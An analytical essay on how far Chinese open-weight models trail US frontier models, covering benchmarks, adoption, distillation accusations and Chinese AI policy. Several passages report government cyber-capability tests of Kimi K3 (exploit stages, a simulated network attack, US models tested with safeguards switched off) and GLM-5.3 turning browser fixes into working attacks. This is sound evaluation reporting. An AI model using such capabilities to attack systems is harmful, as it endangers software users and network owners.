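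The choice of test matters at least as much. A post on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 benchmarks and found open models 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones but 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. Companies can tune a model to a public test, and its questions can leak into training data by accident. The private figure is probably closer to the gap users would notice on unfamiliar work, although it rests on only eight benchmarks.

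These choices can even reverse the apparent trend. The LessWrong post found the gap smallest around R1's release and wider afterwards. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts the gap at close to ten months when V3 came out, only a few weeks before R1, and at between two and three and a half months more recently. Raschka's figures for the gap at release also fall, from 130 days for R1 to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro. Chinese models have probably drawn closer on general public tests since January 2025, but it is much less clear whether they have done so on unfamiliar problems.

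K3.1 Pro came closest. When it went on sale, Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on a separate index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that no open-weight model had scored so well against the frontier before. It did not stay that close for long, and by 3 December Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's scale with 368 points to Kimi's 337.

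### What Kimi K3 could and could not hack

Its predecessor, Kimi K3, shows how much a general score can hide. Moonshot released the 2.8-trillion-parameter model on 16 July 2026, and analysts quoted in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) thought it could narrow the gap to "weeks". A week later, the British institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint test of the model's hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026).

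One part used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model must turn each flaw into a working attack and gets credit for each stage it reaches. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model in this field. The top US models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The difference was starkest at the last stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target. The leading US models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did not reach it on any.

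The other part was a simulated company network of about 20 machines, with a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert around 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading US models. But it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once given initial access.

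The test was preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited what the institutes could run, and the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institutes also switched off the US models' safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The public gets those models with safeguards on, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. For an ordinary criminal, the practical gap may be much smaller than 32% against 76%.

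Moonshot seems to have taken the danger seriously by the autumn. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) describes how the company measured the new model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights. A weak cyber score can therefore be partly the developer's choice. But Moonshot's choice can't explain Barry's estimate of six to seven months, which is based on a different company's model, GLM-5.3.

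### No lasting monopoly

In January 2025, Winter-Levy expected R1 to intensify the race but thought neither country was likely to achieve a lasting monopoly on extremely powerful AI. He therefore argued that both should start thinking about how to live peacefully in a world where several major powers have "highly capable and potentially dangerous AI systems".

So far he has been right, and if anything he included too few actors, because once a company publishes a model's weights, the model is available to far more than the major powers. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that was not the best in the world, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes but not yet shipped them to users.

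A six-month lead can be useful even if it isn't a monopoly, because it gives defenders time to find and repair weaknesses before models with similar abilities become free to download. Winter-Levy's forecast would be less plausible if AI began to speed up its own development so much that a lead of a few months might become permanent. The estimates since 2025 don't show that happening, but they cover only released models.

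### Who uses Chinese models?

In the contest for users, Chinese companies have done best among developers who want a model they can download and change. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) concluded that Chinese open-weight models seemed to have caught up with their global counterparts or pulled ahead of them, in adoption as well as capability. Three kinds of figures support this, and each measures something different:

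- **Downloads.** Longpre and colleagues, in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), found that Chinese developers accounted for about 17% of downloads from Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, and US developers for just under 16%. A download may never lead to any use, and one download can serve millions of people.
- **Derivative models.** These are versions that other developers have adapted from an existing model. In September 2025, 63% of the new ones on Hugging Face came from Chinese models, by the Stanford HAI brief's count. This is better evidence that people are building on the models, though many such versions are experiments.
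- **Usage.** OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many companies' models, found in *State of AI* (2025) that Chinese open-weight models processed about 13% of its traffic on average over a year, and nearly 30% in some weeks. Its customers like to switch between models, so they are not typical. Most people who use ChatGPT, for example, never go near OpenRouter.

None of this puts China ahead in overall AI use, where the closed US services are very large. R1 may have mattered less than its fame implies. In August 2026, SemiAnalysis judged that R1 had seen little economic use, unlike GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. The newsletter Interconnects adds that adoption of open models is "brutally concentrated" in a few of them, and that closed models keep making possible more valuable tasks that people will pay for. Its *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) forecasts that open models will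 spread mainly in repetitive, automated work.

Price has been China's main advantage, but that advantage is shrinking among the most capable models. Epoch AI calculated in January 2025 that R1 rivalled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. In October 2026, K3.1 Pro cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Willison points out that this is half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 but the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. A company that wants to match the frontier has to pay for a very large model, which leaves it less room to undercut competitors.

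Africa is a good test of the argument for adoption, because many developers there can't afford the most expensive models. Quansah thought African countries might turn to China partly because the Diffusion Framework exempted 18 US allies from its limits on chips and restricted more than 120 other countries, many of them African. Washington scrapped the framework two months after he wrote, but cost and availability remained reasons to do so. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimated that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. That supports Quansah's expectation that Africans would adopt Chinese models, but doesn't show that they have gained the means to build their own.

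### Did Chinese companies copy their way to the frontier?

US companies and officials say that some of China's progress comes from training on the answers of American models. OpenAI suspected this early on, in the case of R1. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models and of using the answers to train their own models. The White House made a similar accusation against Chinese companies in April, and the Chinese government rejected it.

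DeepSeek told the referees of its *Nature* paper that it did not copy reasoning from OpenAI's models to train R1. That is plausible, because OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, leaving little to copy. The denial does not cover other companies' models or anything DeepSeek trained later. Anthropic has alleged copying for later models, attributing about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. DeepSeek's total is less than a fifth of the number of examples in R1's final training set.

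If the charge is true, the measured gap is still real, but a lag of three months would partly reflect how freely US companies sell access to their models. A company that learns from a rival's answers can follow closely, but it has to wait for the rival to release something worth copying. US companies could lengthen the lag by policing accounts better or holding back their best models. The lag would be weaker evidence of how quickly Chinese researchers could advance alone.

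Copying might also leave gaps in a model's abilities. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's poor results in hacking. This could happen because the public versions of US models refuse to write exploits, so their answers contain few examples to learn from. But refusals can't explain why Chinese models also lag by about seven months in visual reasoning, and a shortage of computing power or specialised training would produce the same pattern.

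The accusation matters much less in the contest for users. A business choosing a cheap model has little reason to ask where its training data came from, unless a court or government bans the model.

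## How DeepSeek's success was expected to change Chinese AI policy

Chinese companies can lead in downloadable models only as long as their government lets them publish the weights. In his January 2025 conversation with Winter-Levy, Sheehan warned that R1 could eventually make the government less permissive. DeepSeek's success had boosted official confidence, which he called "a double-edged sword". The company would probably get far more resources, but leaders who no longer feared falling behind the United States might decide to control the industry more directly.

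Six months later he and Singer turned this idea into a theory of Chinese AI policy since 2017. When China's leaders think the country is technologically weak, they loosen their grip and use technology to drive economic growth. When they think it is strong, they tighten their grip again. The economy pushes the same way, because a booming economy can absorb the cost of restrictions more easily than a weak one. Singer and Sheehan divide the record into four periods:

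| Period | Lead agency | Signature policy | Economic figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Go-Go", 2017 to early 2020 | Ministry of Science and Technology | National AI development plan (2017) | Annual growth of about 6.5% |
| "Crackdown", 2020 to late 2022 | Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Regulation on recommendation algorithms (2022) | Growth of 8.4% in 2021 |
| "Catch-Up", late 2022 to early 2025 | CAC and National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Interim Measures on generative AI (2023) | Growth of 3.1% in 2022 |
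| "Crossroads", since early 2025 | To be determined | Measures on labelling AI-generated content (2025) | Venture capital for AI start-ups down almost 50% in a year |

The 2017 plan aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. Officials saw the country as catching up and wrote few rules, while provinces and cities competed for AI companies with subsidies and research parks. Chinese start-ups' share of global AI equity funding rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017, when the US share was 38%.

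By 2020 Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, and many in the Communist Party believed China had largely caught up. The CAC, which regulates online content, became the main AI regulator. It worried that personalised feeds would displace the news the party wanted people to see, so it made companies register their recommendation algorithms and pushed them to let users switch personalisation off. Some of its demands, such as a duty to "actively transmit positive energy", were too vague to enforce. In the same years the government stopped the stock market listing of the financial company Ant Group, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and devastated the private tutoring industry.

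ChatGPT's release in November 2022 showed Chinese leaders that China had fallen behind in AI after all. At the same time, the economy was in trouble, people were protesting against Covid lockdowns, and the first US chip controls looked like a possible existential threat to Chinese AI.

### How officials softened the 2023 rules

The rules on generative AI are the best example of the loosening that followed. The CAC's draft of April 2023 required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all their training data and outputs, which was effectively impossible. Chinese scholars held roundtables and published specific amendments. One of them, Zhang Linghan, titled an analysis "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". Companies lobbied more quietly, including Baidu, which had released a limited version of its chatbot a month before the draft. The final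 Interim Measures, issued in July, adopted many of the scholars' suggestions.

The NDRC, China's economic planning agency, signed the measures second, after the CAC and ahead of five other bodies. Signing order indicates influence in the Chinese bureaucracy, and the NDRC had not signed any earlier AI regulation. In a 2026 interview, AI Proem's *Matt Sheehan on China's AI Policies*, Sheehan said he was fairly confident that top leaders had brought in the NDRC to balance the CAC, which he called the "bad cop" of technology policy.

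The loss of confidence gave scholars and companies an argument that officials were now willing to consider. It did not soften policy by itself, since the draft came five months after ChatGPT's release.

Even the softened rules were demanding. Sheehan (2026) explains in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* that a company must register its model and test it before release with thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, from "incitement to subvert state power" to age discrimination. The model must give "correct" answers to at least 90% of them, and the company must screen its training data in a similar way. At first, some companies waited months for approval, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses.

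Approvals then sped up. Companies registered 64 generative AI services with the CAC in 2023 and 238 in 2024. Since the rules took effect in mid-2023, the monthly rate nearly doubled. Singer and Sheehan suggest that officials had grown more confident that they could control what chatbots produce. Officials may also have realised that each chatbot answer reaches only one person, so a stray answer about Tiananmen can't spread the way a viral post can. Sheehan adds that regulators had only a crude understanding of algorithms in 2022 but learned a great deal from years of meetings with companies. Part of the loosening may therefore have come from experience rather than from a belief that China was weak.

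Sheehan also doubts that regulation decides who leads in AI. China had the world's most burdensome AI regulations while its companies were catching up, and he considers capital, research talent and computing power far more important than policy. If he is right, tightening the rules again would not necessarily slow Chinese AI much.

### Confidence or growth?

Singer and Sheehan argue that technological confidence and economic growth moved together until 2025, which made policy fairly predictable. It also makes their theory hard to test, because no one can tell from that period which of the two mattered more. R1 then raised confidence while the economy stayed weak. Rising confidence would point to a new crackdown, and weak growth to continued leniency. Singer and Sheehan made no firm forecast, writing only that leaders might feel readier to impose controls if the economy improved.

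The earlier periods also fit Singer and Sheehan's account less neatly than it suggests. Growth was healthy between 2017 and 2019, yet the rules were light. That could mean confidence matters more than growth, but Singer and Sheehan also point out that the technology was new and nobody had yet developed rules for it. The crackdown began in 2020, when growth fell to 2.3%, and it also hit tutoring and ride-hailing companies, so confidence in Chinese AI can't have been its only cause. That leaves two turning points, each with several plausible explanations.

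Confidence is also hard to measure separately from the policies it is supposed to explain. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of US computing power and was two years behind as a result. Officials who believe him may not feel confident, in which case the theory would predict leniency.

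### Passports and provinces

After R1's release, the first signs of control appeared at DeepSeek. Singer and Sheehan cite reports that officials in Zhejiang, its home province, screened investors before they could meet the company's leaders and told headhunters to stop approaching its staff. Some employees reportedly handed in their passports because they knew things the government could classify as state secrets. In March 2025 regulators also adopted the labelling rules, which required companies to mark AI-generated content from September, both visibly and in the file's metadata.

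There was at least as much evidence of a loose approach. The government was promoting "AI+", a campaign to bring AI into traditional industries that Singer and Sheehan describe as more a rallying cry than a plan. Liaoning province responded with a target of a 100-billion-yuan AI industry by 2027. Elsewhere, local governments and state-owned companies rushed to use DeepSeek's models despite heavy debts. The Carnegie Endowment paper points out that no province could sensibly afford to train a frontier model from scratch, but many could adapt a free one to local needs at a fraction of the cost. This gives the central government a strong domestic reason to keep weights open, besides any influence it gains abroad.

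The measures at DeepSeek also had a different purpose from the crackdown between 2020 and 2022, when the government was reducing the power of large companies and restricting what Chinese users could see. Officials screened DeepSeek's investors and held its employees' passports to protect a company they valued. Both count as control under the theory, which makes the theory too easy to confirm.

Regulation has grown since then, partly because of worries about employment, although in Singer and Sheehan's account a weak economy should lead to less control. Sheehan sometimes asks American and Chinese policy experts to rank the risks of AI, and in early 2024 the Chinese group ranked job losses sixth out of seven. From early 2025, some of the same people told him that official thinking had changed. Labour mediation bodies have since declared that replacing a worker with AI is not a legitimate reason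 for dismissal.

In the 2026 interview, Sheehan described everything since 2023 as one period of rebalancing towards development, with "tons of sort of wiggles". His account was a quick overview, but it differs from the 2025 scheme, in which R1 opened a new period. It also better describes what had happened by the time of the interview.

### Safety promises without red lines

Singer's January 2025 article was about restraints that companies accept voluntarily. In December 2024, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies had signed a set of AI Safety Commitments, which Singer compared with the Seoul Commitments that leading Western developers made at an international summit in May 2024. Some of the wording is identical, and under both, companies promise to look for severe threats by deliberately trying to make their models misbehave, to be open about what the models can and can't do, and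 to set up internal structures for security.

The Chinese text is more detailed on protecting data and infrastructure, and it includes a line on safety measures for open-source projects. But it has no red lines, whereas the Seoul signatories agreed to define in advance which capabilities would be too dangerous and what they would do if a model reached them. Without such a threshold, a company can find that its model is dangerous and release it anyway without clearly breaking its commitments. Singer suggested that red lines may have seemed too restrictive when the government wanted to show that it was not overregulating AI, which fits the cycle theory well.

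Singer still took the Chinese promises seriously. A research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology had announced them, and an earlier pledge from the same industry alliance had helped shape the rules on algorithms and deepfakes. Only one Chinese company, Zhipu (now Z.ai), had signed in Seoul. Singer hoped that more would sign at the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and would publish safety frameworks alongside Western companies. This could serve as "temporary scaffolding" until governments agreed on something firmer.

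The main Chinese result he and Sheehan reported from Paris was a new institution, the China AI Safety and Development Association. It presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, and they found its claim to strong government support credible. They mentioned no new Chinese signatures to the Seoul Commitments.

China's AI safety practices have changed more slowly than its rhetoric. Sheehan said in the 2026 interview that China had no binding safeguards against catastrophic risks from powerful models, and he was fairly sure that Chinese companies tested for these risks much less thoroughly than OpenAI or Anthropic. Shanghai AI Lab is a partial exception because it has developed its own tests for extreme risks. Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark said the lab's results resembled Anthropic's.

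By May 2026 Singer was putting more hope in governments. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) proposed narrow talks on how to test models for extreme risks. Official talks in Geneva in 2024 had made little progress because the United States sent technical experts, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted the chip controls lifted. Singer rejected trading chips for safety promises. He wanted the two sides to compare testing methods without revealing the prompts they use to extract sensitive data. Two months later Xiaomeng Lu, an analyst at Eurasia Group, wrote in DigiChina's *Forum* that the bilateral dialogue was still taking shape.

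### Xi's speech and the export talks

Open weights are difficult for a government that values control, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Xi Jinping urged his audience at the World AI Conference in Shanghai to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing", but also called for monitoring and emergency response systems and for measures "to forestall loss of control".

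Sheehan (2026), in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, read the speech's line on open source as a restatement of existing policy, very similar to a line in a Chinese initiative from 2023. He would have expected a stronger endorsement if leaders were fully committed, since open models are China's biggest selling point abroad. Near the end, Xi quoted an ancient saying about wise people adapting to change, which Sheehan took as a hint that the policy could change too. Sheehan also cautioned that "loss of control" has several meanings in Chinese policy, including machines escaping human control and the state losing control of a technology.

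Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies knew of no earlier time Xi had used the phrase about AI specifically. Lu thought that officials had treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern while those models lagged, and were taking it more seriously now that the models were close to the frontier. Singer and Sheehan's theory also predicts tighter control as Chinese AI gets stronger, but because officials then believe the industry can withstand it. New tests for hacking or biological risks would fit Lu's explanation better, while another campaign against powerful companies would better fit Singer and Sheehan's.

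Officials were already discussing restrictions before the speech. Cheung and Wang cite a Reuters report from 7 July that the Ministry of Commerce had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models. Officials at the meetings also raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as a national security offence. Like the passports at DeepSeek, these ideas are about keeping valuable technology in China.

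The ministry runs China's export licensing system, which it already uses for rare earths. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China noted that the ministry would first have to decide whether posting weights online counts as an export. She guessed that the government would look for a compromise that lets companies sell access to a new model immediately but requires them to pass a security review before publishing its weights.

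Chinese legal scholars have proposed sorting models into tiers. At a roundtable convened by the Supreme People's Court in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested that general-purpose models should need only a regulatory filing, while frontier models should face a security assessment and export controls. Technology relevant to national security would normally stay closed. By late July, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster was explaining the reasoning behind this tiered approach to the public, but as of mid-August the approach was not yet part of any legislation.

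Alibaba's decisions in 2026 are weaker evidence of a change in policy. The company offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its paid service, then resumed publishing the weights of its top models with Qwen 3.8. Sheehan considered the closed release a corporate decision. Alibaba has more reason than a start-up to keep a model closed because its large cloud business lets it serve many users itself and sell them other services.

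### The crackdown that hasn't come

Graham Webster, a China scholar at Stanford University, objects that observers have predicted an end to open releases since R1, yet the releases have continued. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that the government could stop them at any time, so it evidently did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. He compares asking whether China will crack down to the years US political scientists spent asking why China had not democratised as it grew richer. He thinks they might have learned more by studying how Chinese politics actually worked.

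He also explains why officials may be calm. A dissident would need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run the best models at full capacity, and would still have to reach people through a closely monitored internet. Cyberattacks are a more plausible trigger for restrictions, but China was already vulnerable to them. Because US companies are ahead, Chinese officials can expect those companies to run into new dangers first, which would give officials time to block the next Chinese release.

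Webster's objection counts more against confident predictions of a ban than against Sheehan, who said only that tighter control "might" come later. The best reply is that past releases show only that those models were below the government's threshold for blocking them. Webster accepts that such a threshold probably exists. Kimi K3 was well behind the top US models at hacking, so the government's decision to allow it is little evidence of how it would treat a future model that matches them.

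It is less clear that officials would recognise such a model in time. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, Aqib Zakaria doubted that Chinese regulators check for hacking or biological capabilities. His colleague Irene Zhang replied that the CAC is probably in close contact with the companies, and cited Sheehan's point that the registration system works differently in practice than on paper. Sheehan discussed the problem with the writer Kevin Xu in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, named after the model whose hacking ability led Anthropic to restrict access to it. In one scenario they considered, the Chinese state would organise a similar restricted release, giving ministries and large state-owned companies access first.

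Webster had expected that officials might accept targeted precautions and leave open releases alone, and events so far have supported this view. Chinese laboratory leaders at the July conference reported no government pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). In November, Moonshot took such a precaution with K3.1 Pro, reducing the model's ability to write exploits before publishing its weights.

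The government could also tighten control without an obvious crackdown. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3 for 11 days before it published the weights, and to K3.1 Pro for 12. A short security review would fit into that gap, and outsiders might not notice it. A wait of several months, like those some companies faced under the 2023 rules, would do a company much more harm, because a competitor could publish a better model in the meantime.
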